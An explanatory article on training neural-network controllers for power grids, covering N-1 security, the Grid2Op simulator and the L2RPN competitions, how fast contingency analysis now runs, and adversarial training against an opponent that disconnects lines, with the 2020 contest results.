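# Adversarial training of power grid controllers and the limits of testing them in simulation

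## How a power grid is kept secure and what a learned controller does

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to the people who use it. Operators in control centres work around the clock to monitor the flows, switch equipment in and out, and tell power plants to produce more or less. Researchers now train neural networks to make some of these decisions. A network that can choose operating actions from grid measurements is a learned controller, which most papers call an "agent". Some researchers also use adversarial training, in which a second program disconnects power lines or falsifies measurements so that the controller learns to handle rare or hostile conditions. Nearly all training and testing happens in simulators, so a central question for the field is how well good results in a simulator predict performance on a real grid.

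### Lines, limits and cascades

High-voltage lines meet at substations, where power plants also connect and transformers lower the voltage for local distribution. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a primer for machine-learning researchers, lists three conditions that operators must maintain everywhere and at all times: equipment stays within its thermal limits, voltage stays near its nominal value, and generation matches consumption.

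The thermal limit matters most for what follows. The heat that current produces in a line grows with the square of the current, so 20% more current produces 44% more heat. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, the current can jump to a tree or the ground. Protection equipment therefore disconnects, or "trips", a line that stays overloaded for too long.

When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying shifts to the remaining lines. Electricity spreads over all available paths, with more of it taking those with less resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen plant to a chosen customer. Suppose a distant plant sends 240 megawatts (MW) to a city over three identical lines, each carrying 80 MW and limited to 100 MW. If a storm knocks one out, the other two carry 120 MW each, 20% over the limit. If nobody steps in, the grid's own protection disconnects one of them, leaving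 the last line with all 240 MW, well over twice its limit. The protection then disconnects that line too, and the city loses power.

Something like this happened in the Balkans, according to *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. At 12:09 on a very hot day, a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro short-circuited through nearby vegetation. Twelve minutes later, a line between Albania and Greece did the same. Overcurrent protection then disconnected three more lines, voltage collapsed, and all or part of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and Croatia lost power.

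Research on learned controllers mostly models the overload cascade, but blackouts can start in other ways. ENTSO-E (2026) traced the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to fast voltage rises and to generators disconnecting one after another.

### The N-1 rule

Operators guard against cascades by following the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. (N stands for the full set of components.) The European Union's guideline on transmission system operation, available on EUR-Lex, makes the rule law. The unplanned loss of a component is called a contingency. Each operator keeps a list of contingencies and must simulate them against the current state of the grid at least every 15 minutes.

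The three-line grid fails this test even though every line is at only 80% of its capacity. If nobody is to act after a line is lost, the other two must be able to carry all the power. The plant can therefore send at most 200 MW over lines that could together carry 300 MW, which leaves a third of their capacity unused.

The operator can use more of this capacity by waiting to act until a line fails. Suppose the city also has a small, expensive gas plant. The operator could run it at 40 MW all day, so that the three lines carry only 200 MW between them. This is called preventive action because it happens before any loss. In corrective action, the operator would let the lines carry 240 MW and shift 40 MW to the gas plant only if a line fails, within the few minutes that the other lines can bear an overload. European rules call this "curative" action. The *Methodology for coordinating operational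 security analysis* (2019), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, explicitly allows for temporary overloads of an accepted duration in its definition.

Preventive action costs money every hour, even if the loss of a component it guards against never happens. Corrective action costs little until a component is lost, but the grid's security then depends on a correct and timely response.

The N-1 rule also applies again after every loss, so the remaining grid must be able to survive one more. Before the Balkan blackout of June 2024, advance checks had found the grid N-1 secure. After the first line was lost, nobody detected that another loss would overload other lines, and ENTSO-E lists that failure among the root causes of the blackout.

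Corrective action in particular depends on operators having accurate information about the grid and on their commands getting through. A control centre receives measurements from remote substations, and sends switching commands back to them and instructions to power plants. Engineers call such a system cyber-physical because operators monitor and control its physical equipment, such as lines and transformers, through sensors, communication links and software. Any of these can fail, and an attacker can block a command or alter a reading. Under the EU guideline on EUR-Lex, the loss of a control centre's essential tools for more than 30 minutes counts as an emergency state, as does a breached operating limit. Operators can also lack information without any attack. After the 2024 blackout, ENTSO-E advised the affected operators to check whether they monitored enough of their neighbours' grids.

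### Redirecting power

Operators have two main ways to relieve an overloaded line. One is redispatch, which changes the planned output of power plants, as with the city's gas plant above. It works predictably, but someone has to pay for the more expensive fuel and compensate the plants that cut back.

A topology action instead changes the grid's connections, either by switching a line in or out or by rearranging a substation. In a substation, lines, generators and customers' loads attach to metal bars called busbars. If everything is on one busbar, or on two busbars joined together, the substation acts as a single junction. An operator can split it by putting some elements on one busbar and the rest on another, which changes the routes along which power flows.

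Suppose instead that line A has half the resistance of lines B and C, and that the plant has two generators, one producing 80 MW and the other 160 MW. Line A now carries 120 MW, which is above its limit, while B and C carry 60 MW each. The operator splits the plant's substation so that the smaller generator feeds only line A and the larger one feeds B and C. All three lines then carry 80 MW. This costs almost nothing, and neither generator has to change its output. But the smaller generator is now connected only through line A and will be cut off if that line fails. A topology action can therefore remove an overload but leave the grid less able to withstand the next contingency.

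The choice is hard because there are so many possible arrangements. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmark tasks designed with grid operators, gives the example of a substation with four lines, two generators and one load. Seven elements on two busbars give 128 arrangements, of which 55 remain as possible actions once mirror images and unworkable cases are removed. On larger test grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000. Operators choose among them largely from experience, and Marchesini and colleagues know of no tractable way to compute the best topology for a large grid.

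That is one reason for the interest in learned controllers. Another is that grids are changing. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) cites projections that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable power sources falls by about 40%. Wind and solar power make flows harder to predict, so operators have more situations to check and less time for each, and simulating them all during operation takes too much computing time. A learned controller does most of its computing beforehand, in training. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), written at the French transmission operator RTE, gives this as the main attraction.

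### Learning by trial and error

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward. On a grid, the state is the flow on each line, the output of each plant, the demand at each substation and the connections between them at a given moment. The action can be a topology action, a redispatch or doing nothing. The policy is the rule that chooses an action for each state, and here a neural network implements it. An episode is one run, for example a simulated week, and it ends early if the grid blacks out.

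The aim is to find a policy that makes the weighted sum of the rewards in an episode as large as possible, on average over the episodes that might occur:

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T$$

Each *r* is the reward at the step given by its subscript, *T* is the last step, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, the value van der Sar and colleagues used in their experiments, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. At first the network acts more or less at random. Over many thousands of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to make actions that led to higher totals more likely.

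The designers have to choose the reward, and one that looks sensible can have flaws. The simplest gives a point for every step without a blackout. A common alternative, which van der Sar and colleagues set out, rewards spare capacity. A line's margin *M* is the unused fraction of its limit, or zero if the line is overloaded, and the line contributes 1 − (1 − *M*)² to the reward. In the original three-line grid, each line has a margin of 0.2 and the total is 1.08. Cutting the flow to the N-1-secure 200 MW raises the total to 1.67, as it should. But if one line fails at the original flow, the two remaining lines are overloaded and contribute nothing, while the failed line carries no current and so, if one takes the formula literally, contributes a full point. The total is then 1.00, only slightly lower than before the failure, although the grid is minutes away from a blackout. Marchesini and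 colleagues avoid this in their benchmark by giving each disconnected line a fixed penalty, except in tasks that handle safety through separate constraints.

Competitive controllers also combine neural networks with rules taken from grid practice, which van der Sar and colleagues found in every solution they surveyed. Nearly all the learned controllers in the survey run the network only when a line nears its limit, on average at 93% loading, and most reconnect lost lines by a fixed rule.

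### Grid2Op

A partly trained controller could cause a blackout on a real grid, so controllers learn by trial and error in a simulator. Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source package from RTE, which advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives the grid's state and picks an action, and Grid2Op calculates the resulting power flows.

Several rules imitate the limits of real equipment. By default, a controller can change one substation and switch one line per step, and must then wait before touching the same element again. In the default settings that van der Sar and colleagues report, a line trips if it stays above its limit for more than two steps in a row, or immediately if it exceeds twice its limit. A line that trips from overload stays out for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes. In the three-line example, a controller would have roughly ten minutes after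 the storm to keep the city from losing power. The episode ends ("game over") as soon as any load or generator is disconnected, so with the split substation described above, losing line A would end the episode.

Grid2Op also omits parts of the problem by design. The environment handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so the controller's main task is to prevent overloads. The basic rules do not require N-1 security, so a controller can run every line close to its limit without penalty unless the designers include line failures.

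Grid simulators come in three broad levels of detail:

- **Power flow calculation** solves for the steady voltages and line flows that follow from given generation, demand and connections. It produces a snapshot of the grid after things have settled, and this is the level at which Grid2Op works.
- **Electromechanical simulation**, also called RMS (root-mean-square) simulation, follows the seconds and minutes after a disturbance, as generators speed up or slow down and voltages swing. It tracks the size and timing of the alternating current's wave but not its exact shape.
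- **Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation** computes the voltage and current waveforms themselves, typically in steps of microseconds. It can reproduce the fast electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines, and it runs far more slowly than a power flow calculation.

A controller can only learn about events that its simulator can produce, and Grid2Op's snapshots miss events such as the fast voltage rises of the Iberian blackout.

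### The competitions

RTE created a series of public contests based on this kind of simulation, called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first, which ran for six weeks from May 2019 and used a toy grid with 14 substations and an earlier simulator. Later rounds used Grid2Op with grids of 36 and 118 substations and added planned maintenance, redispatch, batteries and more renewable power. From late 2020, some rounds also included an opponent, a program that disconnects lines during the run.

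Much of the research uses the scoring scale from these contests. For each scenario, a controller scores -100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as a controller that never acts, and 80 for keeping the grid running to the end. It can earn up to 20 more points for lower operating costs, chiefly from smaller energy losses. The final score is the average across scenarios. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reviews the 2020 contest, in which the scenarios were 24 separate weeks of 2,016 steps each. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won the track that included an opponent, with 59.26 points.

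A controller that completes three weeks out of four, and does no better than inaction in the fourth, averages 60, so a score of 59 does not mean that the grid survived 59% of the time. The scale is also uneven. Marot and colleagues, who ran the contest, found that near zero, a difference of a few time steps could lower a controller's score by up to 20 points. No team earned any of the points for lower costs.

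The best entries also did not rely on learning alone. In 2020, the top ten controllers in each track all tried out candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one. The runner-up in the track that tested unfamiliar mixes of renewable power used no learning. It simulated a fixed list of 200 topology actions and picked from those. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second- and third-place teams in the 2022 contest also had no learned controller.

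Most of this research is about either advising human operators or controlling a simulated grid. Marot and colleagues have in mind an assistant for operators, not a fully autonomous system. The 2021 contest followed that idea by letting a controller raise an alarm when it needed human help. It scored the controller on whether the alarm came early enough before a failure and pointed to the right part of the grid.

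## Why simulating every outage during operation becomes too costly

The claim that simulating every contingency during operation takes too much computing time dates from 2020 and needs checking against current figures, because researchers have since built much faster tools.

### Checking the coming hours

The check that European rules require every 15 minutes covers the grid's present state. Operators also check forecasts, which gives them time to arrange a remedy. The procedure has five steps:

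1. Forecast the generation, demand and planned maintenance at a set of future time points, such as every hour of the next day.
2. For one time point, remove a single component from the computer model of the grid.
3. Run a power flow calculation to find the flows and voltages that would follow.
4. List every line above its limit and every voltage outside its permitted range. Then put the component back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next one.
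5. Look for a remedy, such as a topology action or redispatch, and check all the outages again with the remedy in place, because it may have created new problems.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that German operators spend about 45 minutes of their planning process looking for topology actions by hand, and that Belgian operators try to finish in under 30. A program that helps them has to propose actions within about 15 minutes, so that operators have time to review them.

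Step 3 takes more computation as the number of outages grows. The equations that relate voltages to power are nonlinear, so the standard method, Newton-Raphson, starts from a guess at the voltages. It calculates how much power each part of the grid would supply or consume at those voltages, compares this with the forecast, and corrects the voltages until the difference is negligible. Engineers call this an AC power flow. They often use a simpler "DC" version, which still describes an alternating-current grid but ignores losses and assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value. This makes the equations linear and much faster to solve, but the method cannot detect voltage problems.

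### Counting the calculations

Omnes and colleagues argue that operators cannot keep simulating every outage. Operators used to work with forecasts at three-hour intervals and refresh them every three hours, but they are moving towards 15 minutes for both. The time available for computing does not grow to match, so they cannot study every contingency at the finer resolution. The researchers propose training a controller beforehand to address this.

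Shortening the forecast intervals quickly increases the work. The largest grid in the competitions has 118 substations and 186 lines. A 24-hour forecast at three-hour intervals has 8 time points, so checking the loss of each line takes 186 × 8 = 1,488 power flows. At 15-minute intervals, there are 96 time points and the check takes 17,856 power flows. Operators would also refresh the forecast 96 times a day instead of 8, so the daily total would rise 144-fold, from 11,904 to about 1.7 million.

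That covers only single outages, but a storm can take out several lines at once. The same grid has 17,205 possible pairs of lines and 1,055,240 possible triples, and each would need its own power flow at every time point.

Remedies multiply the work again. Marchesini and colleagues give a formula for the number of useful configurations of a substation with two busbars, where *L*, *G* and *D* are the numbers of lines, generators and loads:

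$$N=2^{L+G+D-1}-2^{G+D}-1$$

The first term is the number of ways to divide the elements between the busbars, treating mirror images as one. The subtracted terms remove unusable arrangements, mainly those that put every line on the same busbar. For the earlier example with four lines, two generators and one load, this gives 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. Testing all 55 against the loss of each of the 186 lines takes 10,230 power flows for a single time point. For a substation with 65,000 configurations, it takes about 12 million. Changing two substations at once multiplies their counts, so even two substations with 55 configurations each have 3,025 combinations.

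### How much faster solvers help

Whether these totals are too large depends on how long each power flow takes. Titz, Witthaut and colleagues (2025) timed the LightSim2Grid solver in *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization*. Donnot, who co-wrote the 2020 argument, wrote the solver for Grid2Op. On the 186-line grid, it ran 3,764 full AC power flows per second on a single processor core. At that speed, the 17,856 power flows take about 5 seconds, and the 1.7 million for a whole day take less than 8 minutes.

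Real transmission grids are larger. *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues, 2026) compares solvers on a model with 2,869 nodes and 3,804 single outages. LightSim2Grid took 2.35 milliseconds per outage on one core and an average of 0.126 milliseconds on 80 cores. Simulating all the outages at 96 time points would therefore take about 14 minutes on one core or 46 seconds on 80, excluding data loading. A single server can thus check all single outages of a large grid well within the 15 minutes between refreshes.

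Graphics processors (GPUs) offer another way to do this. Each round of Newton-Raphson solves a set of linear equations described by a matrix, *J*, and removing one line changes only a few of its entries:

$$J_{\text{outage}}=J+RKR^{\top}$$

Here *R* marks the two ends of the lost line and *K* is a four-by-four matrix. The Woodbury identity, a standard result in algebra, gives the inverse of the changed matrix from the inverse of *J* and the inverse of another four-by-four matrix. The solver can therefore invert the large matrix once and reuse the result for every outage, with some further iterations because the voltages change too. Hunkemöller and colleagues tested two versions. The faster one solved only about 90% of the outages, while the slower one solved about 99%, as many as the conventional solvers, at 0.342 milliseconds each. They conclude that one GPU does roughly the work of 80 well-used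 processor cores, which is useful but far below the hundredfold gains that can appear in comparisons with slow software.

Much larger gains require an approximation. Titz and colleagues linearise the AC equations around the grid's state before the outage, which keeps voltages and losses in the calculation. One GPU then handles 38.7 million outages per second on the 186-line grid and 1.5 million on the 2,869-node grid. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) reports speeds on the order of billions of outages per second for the cruder DC method. The linearised AC method is least accurate when voltages leave their permitted range, which is when operators most need it. It usually still detects the violation but gets its size wrong. In one example, splitting a substation lowered the voltage on a busbar from 225 to 198 kilovolts, but the method predicted 201.

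The table below applies these speeds to one 96-point forecast. It assumes that simulating the loss of two or three components takes no longer than simulating the loss of one, so it underestimates the times for multiple outages.

| Grid | Components lost at once | Power flows | Full AC calculation | Linearised AC, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186 lines | 1 | 17,856 | 5 seconds (1 core) | under 1 second |
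| 186 lines | 2 | 1.65 million | 7 minutes (1 core) | under 1 second |
| 186 lines | 3 | 101 million | 7.5 hours (1 core) | 3 seconds |
| 2,869 nodes | 1 | 365,184 | 46 seconds (80 cores) | under 1 second |
| 2,869 nodes | 2 | 694 million | 24 hours (80 cores) | 8 minutes |
| 2,869 nodes | 3 | 880 billion | 3.5 years (80 cores) | 7 days |

On a large grid, checking every pair of outages with the full equations still takes far too long, and checking every triple takes too long even with the approximation. The usual solution is screening, in which a fast method shortlists the outages that look worst and the full calculation runs only on those. However, the fast method can miss a severe case. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) points out that many screening methods rank outages by rules of thumb and cannot ensure that the most critical ones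 stay on the shortlist. The method it proposes is designed to guarantee how well the shortlist covers the severe cases, at a level the user can adjust.

The N-1 rule applies again after each loss, so operators can recheck single outages once a component has failed instead of checking all pairs in advance. On the 2,869-node grid, 80 cores could recheck them for the current state in half a second. In the Balkan blackout of June 2024, the first two line failures were 12 minutes apart. That would have been ample time for the calculation itself, provided that operators' models included the first failure and enough of the neighbouring grids.

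### Searching for a remedy

The number of possible remedies is a harder problem. On one of the two European grids that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, operators can rearrange 67 substations in a total of 168,596 ways and disconnect any of 318 lines and transformers. Allowing up to three rearrangements and two disconnections gives more than 10¹⁹ combinations.

Their program samples this space with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the grid's connections, keeps the best results and changes those again. To give operators a choice, it keeps the best results for different amounts of switching, from near-normal arrangements to heavily altered ones. A GPU tests tens of thousands of candidates per second against the list of outages, using the DC approximation. In the three minutes allowed, the search covers a few million candidates, a tiny fraction of the total.

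The program then checks selected candidates with the full AC equations. It starts with the 20 outages that looked worst in the DC calculation and discards any candidate that does badly on them. It then tests the remaining candidates against the whole list of outages. The process takes less than 15 minutes, including about seven to read and prepare the grid data. Planners at both operators are now testing the program.

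Planners cannot be sure that this search has found the best remedy, but they mainly need a good one in time. The search reduces the computation enough for day-ahead planning, but it is too slow for corrective action, which has to follow an outage within minutes. A trained neural network can propose an action almost at once, although Westerbeck and colleagues note that this works for situations that resemble its training data. Many controllers also simulate a shortlist of actions before choosing one, which adds back some of the computation.

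### Replacing the solver with a neural network

Some researchers replace the power flow calculation with a neural network, called a surrogate, that learns from solved examples to predict the flows or voltages directly. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a surrogate ran about 145 times faster than Newton-Raphson on large grids. The paper then tests whether surrogates remain accurate after an outage, as a security check requires.

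Dogoulis and colleagues trained two network designs in several sizes, using only intact grids, and compared their errors on 2,000 intact cases and 2,000 cases with a line removed. On a 14-node grid, the mean squared error of the most accurate network rose from 0.051 to 1.467. On the 118-node grid, the lowest error of any network rose from 0.113 to 4.184. The lack of outages in the training data probably explains much of the increase. When the researchers generated training examples with a 10% chance of a line outage, the 14-node network's error fell from 1.467 to 0.078.

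*PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for surrogates, found the same pattern across more designs. Neural networks trained only on the intact grid generally did poorly after one or two outages, and training on single outages improved results in both cases. None satisfied the power flow equations as closely as Newton-Raphson. The training set may not need to include every outage. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) found that a small set of high-impact outages was enough for the related problem of choosing the cheapest workable output for each power plant.

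Results from 2026 conflict on how accurate surrogates remain after outages. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) tested a single neural network on 13 grids with two random outages at a time. On the 14-node grid, its average voltage error roughly doubled, but only to 0.07% of nominal voltage, and errors on most of the other grids stayed small. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) found that a different surrogate became 10 to 100 times less accurate after one or two outages, even when it received the new connections as input. A surrogate's accuracy after an outage depends heavily on its design and training, so operators would have to test it for their own grid. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) still describes transfer from small grids to larger ones as an open problem.

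Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, predict voltages after an outage using a network trained only on the intact grid. Their method leaves the lost line in the model and adds power at its two ends to exactly cancel its effect on the rest of the grid. The right amount depends on the voltages, so the method alternates between predicting the voltages with the network and updating the added power. On a synthetic Texas grid with 6,717 nodes, this settled within 20 rounds for every outage they examined, though they excluded lines whose loss would split the grid. The method was more accurate than the DC method and faster than Newton-Raphson, although the network ran on a high-end GPU and Newton-Raphson on eight parallel CPU workers. The power levels implied by its predictions still differed from the specified ones by up to 6%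 on a normalised measure, a mismatch that Newton-Raphson reduces to almost nothing.

Exact solvers are now fast enough for single outages, so operators have little need for the time that surrogates save. Surrogates could be more useful for screening multiple outages, but linearised methods can also do this and need no training.

### The seconds after a fault

None of these calculations can show what happens before the grid settles, or whether it settles at all. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, consider a short circuit that lasts a fraction of a second, after which the line returns to service. The grid's connections are the same before and after, so a power flow calculation shows no problem. But the disturbance makes generators speed up and slow down relative to each other, and the resulting power swings can overload a transformer elsewhere.

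Almada and colleagues use a simplified model of these swings to choose which faults to simulate in detail. The model runs quickly because it holds voltages fixed and treats the swings as linear, but with fixed voltages it could not reproduce the voltage rises of the Iberian blackout. They state that their tests on the 118-node grid do not demonstrate a complete real-time system.

More detailed checks take much longer. In *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks*, Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues (2025) examined every outage of one or two components (lines, transformers and generators) on a version of the 118-node grid. For each case, they looked for a workable operating state, checked whether the grid had split into parts, and calculated whether small oscillations would die out or grow. A case took about 30 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long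 as a LightSim2Grid power flow on a grid of this size. All 57,122 cases, which include each pair in both orders, took about five hours on 384 cores. Nearly 10% failed at least one check.

That was for one operating state. At the same rate, checking only the 239 single outages at 96 time points would take about two hours, eight times the interval between refreshes. Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues note that the work divides almost perfectly among processors, so a much larger cluster could finish in time for a grid of this size. But their method tests only the response to small disturbances, and EMT simulation of a large fault takes even more computation. Westerbeck and colleagues left dynamic stability out of their automated checks because of the computation required, and rely on operators to study it where necessary.

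The 2020 argument therefore no longer holds for single outages in steady state. It still holds for exhaustive checks of multiple outages on large grids, and most strongly for dynamics. But training in Grid2Op does not help with dynamics, because Grid2Op calculates only steady states. A controller trained there can still reduce the time it takes to find a remedy in the minutes after an outage.

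## Training against an opponent that disconnects lines by a fixed rule

A controller can learn to handle the sudden loss of a line only if lines fail suddenly during its training, but Grid2Op's basic rules do not include such failures. Omnes and colleagues therefore added an opponent that receives the same observations as the controller and, at each step, either disconnects a line or does nothing.

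### A game between two policies

The controller tries to make the total reward in an episode as large as possible, and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. If π is the controller's policy, ψ the opponent's policy and *R* the reward at each step, the two best policies satisfy a pair of equations:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\Big|\,\pi,\psi^*\Big]\qquad\qquad \psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\Big|\,\pi^*,\psi\Big]$$

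𝔼 is the average over possible episodes. π\* is the policy that earns the most reward against ψ\*, and ψ\* is the permitted policy that reduces π\*'s reward the most. Neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

This gives the controller a guaranteed minimum. If π\* earns 1,500 points on average against ψ\*, it must earn at least 1,500 on average against every other permitted opponent, because by definition none does more damage than ψ\*. Omnes and colleagues conclude that a controller that withstands the best opponent also withstands all the others.

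The guarantee applies only to the average across episodes, so single episodes can still end in a blackout. It covers only permitted attacks, so if the opponent may disconnect ten particular lines, the guarantee does not extend to an eleventh. It also requires the opponent to be the most damaging one for that particular controller, since an attack that cripples one controller may have little effect on another that acts differently.

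Competition organisers have to choose an opponent in advance and give every participant the same one. Only the controller then improves, and it needs to do well only against that opponent. Nobody has searched for the opponent policy that would hurt the controller most, so its performance no longer has a guaranteed minimum. For example, if the chosen opponent never disconnects line A, the controller could learn to leave a generator connected only through that line, as in the split substation described earlier, and training would never penalise it. On a real grid, a storm could disconnect line A and cut off the generator.

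Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed opponent will probably differ from ψ\*. Unlike later researchers, they did not train an opponent, because they would have needed a varied set of reliable controllers to train it against.

### The weighted random opponent

An opponent that could disconnect a line at every step would soon make any grid impossible to run. Omnes and colleagues therefore set several limits for the 2020 competition:

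- The opponent disconnects one line at a time and keeps it out for four hours, during which the controller cannot reconnect it.
- It can attack once in each 24-hour period.
- It can attack only ten lines, on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. These lines also undergo planned maintenance, so controllers have already had to manage without them.
- It pays for each attack from a budget that grows by a fixed amount at every step. An attack costs 1, and the opponent cannot attack if it has less than that.

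A day has 288 five-minute steps, so a budget that grew by 1/288 per step would allow one attack a day. The budget adds little here because the attacks are identical and a daily limit already applies. It would matter more if some attacks used more of the budget than others, because the opponent would then have to build up enough budget for the larger ones. Under these limits, a one-week episode contains at most seven attacks, and attacks keep a line disconnected for at most 28 of the 168 hours.

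The researchers wanted the attacks to be dangerous, but they also wanted them spread fairly evenly over the ten lines. This seemed more realistic to them, and it made the opponent harder for participants to predict. They expressed the second aim as a penalty added to the total that the opponent minimises:

$$\mu\cdot\max_{i,j}|n_i-n_j|$$

Here *n* is the number of times the opponent has attacked a given line, and μ sets the weight on spreading attacks evenly across lines. Seven attacks on the same line give a gap of 7, while single attacks on seven different lines give a gap of 1. Without the penalty, the most damaging policy might be to attack the same weak line every day.

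They did not solve this problem exactly. They wrote a simple rule that serves both aims and called it the weighted random opponent. In each 24-hour period, it picks a moment at random, with every moment equally likely. It then picks line *i* with probability

$$p_i=\frac{\rho_i/\alpha_i}{\sum_j \rho_j/\alpha_j}$$

where ρ is the line's current loading as a share of its limit and α is its average loading over time.

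Suppose the opponent chooses among ten lines. One usually runs at 80% of its limit and is now at 88%, a ratio of 1.1. Another usually runs at 30% and is now at 60%, a ratio of 2. The other eight are at their usual levels, so each has a ratio of 1. The ratios add up to 11.1, so the opponent picks the second line with a probability of 18% and the first with a probability of 10%, although the first is much closer to its limit. A uniformly random choice would give each line 10%. The rule therefore mildly favours lines that are unusually loaded, although Marot and colleagues describe the opponent as disconnecting one of the most loaded lines. The rule also ignores how losing a line would affect the rest of the grid, so the opponent can easily miss the most damaging attack.

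A controller can also learn the patterns in a fixed rule. If every attack lasts exactly four hours, the controller can count on getting the line back then. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the organisers of the next contest drew the durations at random, between two and eight hours, so that controllers would not learn to predict the opponent. They still let the opponent disconnect only one line at a time, since a more aggressive opponent could have turned the contest into a game far removed from real operation.

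### A score for being prepared

A controller can survive attacks by preparing for them or by responding well afterwards. Omnes and colleagues designed a score that measures only preparation. At every step, they simulate losing each of the ten lines in turn, before the controller can respond. An outage scores *S* = 1 if no other line goes over its limit and *S* = 0 otherwise.

The ten results have to become one number. A plain average can hide a single very dangerous line, while taking the worst result treats one unsafe outage as no better than ten. The researchers chose something in between. They sort the results from worst to best and give them exponentially decreasing weights:

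$$w_j=\exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,S_{(j)}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *n* is the number of lines and *S*₍ⱼ₎ is the *j*-th lowest result. The original formula does not divide by the total weight, but dividing makes a perfect score equal to 1. The researchers set λ so that the worst 20% of outages carry 95% of the weight.

With ten lines, that means the worst two. Each weight is *q* = exp(−λ/9) times the previous one, so the first two weights make up (1 − *q*²)/(1 − *q*¹⁰) of the total. The *q*¹⁰ term is negligible, so 1 − *q*² must be about 0.95. This gives *q* ≈ 0.224 and λ ≈ 13.5.

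Now suppose that exactly one outage would cause an overload. That outage gets the largest weight, 1, out of a total of about 1.29. The other nine contribute the remaining 0.29, so the score is 0.29/1.29, or about 0.22. Each further unsafe outage multiplies the score by *q* again.

| Unsafe outages out of ten | Exponentially weighted score | Plain average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
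| 1 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0 |

The score is therefore much closer to the worst case than to the average. This suits the N-1 rule, which a grid breaks if even one outage would be unsafe. Averaged over a week, the score mostly reflects the share of time when the grid could have lost any of the ten lines without an overload. It does not measure how severe an overload would be, so a line at 101% of its limit counts the same as one at 180%.

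The researchers note that these simulations can take a lot of computation but are needed only for evaluation. A controller using the faster solvers described earlier could run the same ten checks before every decision.

### Results from the 2020 competition

Omnes and colleagues tested four strong entries from two 2020 contests on the same grid, and trained no controllers themselves. Only the later contest included the opponent. The team ran all four entries and two simple baselines under both sets of conditions. The score without the opponent measures clean performance, meaning how well a controller does when nothing attacks it.

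| Controller | Entered the contest with an opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Only reconnects lost lines | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Never acts | Baseline | 0 | 0 |

Under attack by the opponent, zenghsh3 lost two-thirds of its score, while rl_agnet lost only 14%. The three entries from the contest with an opponent also performed better than zenghsh3 without attacks, so there is no sign here that robustness reduced clean performance. However, the highest clean score was a poor guide to robustness, because lujixiang, which achieved it, lost 39% of its score under attack. Even without attacks, lujixiang failed one scenario, but it made up for this with low energy losses.

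The researchers then switched the opponent off and calculated the N-1 score throughout the 24 test weeks. Rl_agnet had the highest score at all times of the week and in almost every scenario. Suddenly losing any one of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the baseline that only reconnects lines, so rl_agnet was evidently taking preventive action. In the weeks with the highest demand, no controller stayed secure for long.

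Binbinchen and lujixiang did no better on the N-1 score than the reconnecting baseline, despite their high contest scores. The researchers think these two controllers probably rely on corrective action, which the score does not measure because the test ends before the controller responds. If so, the opponent alone cannot explain why rl_agnet prepares for attacks, since the same contest also produced two controllers that mostly repair the damage.

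The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only one strong controller from the contest without an opponent, and Omnes and colleagues say they cannot draw a firm conclusion from it. The entries also differ in much more than their exposure to attacks. For example, van der Sar and colleagues report in their survey that binbinchen uses only 208 topology actions and learned to imitate a greedy search before it began reinforcement learning. They add that the earlier contest allowed only topology actions, while the later one also allowed redispatch. Omnes and colleagues, however, treat the opponent as the only major difference between the contests.

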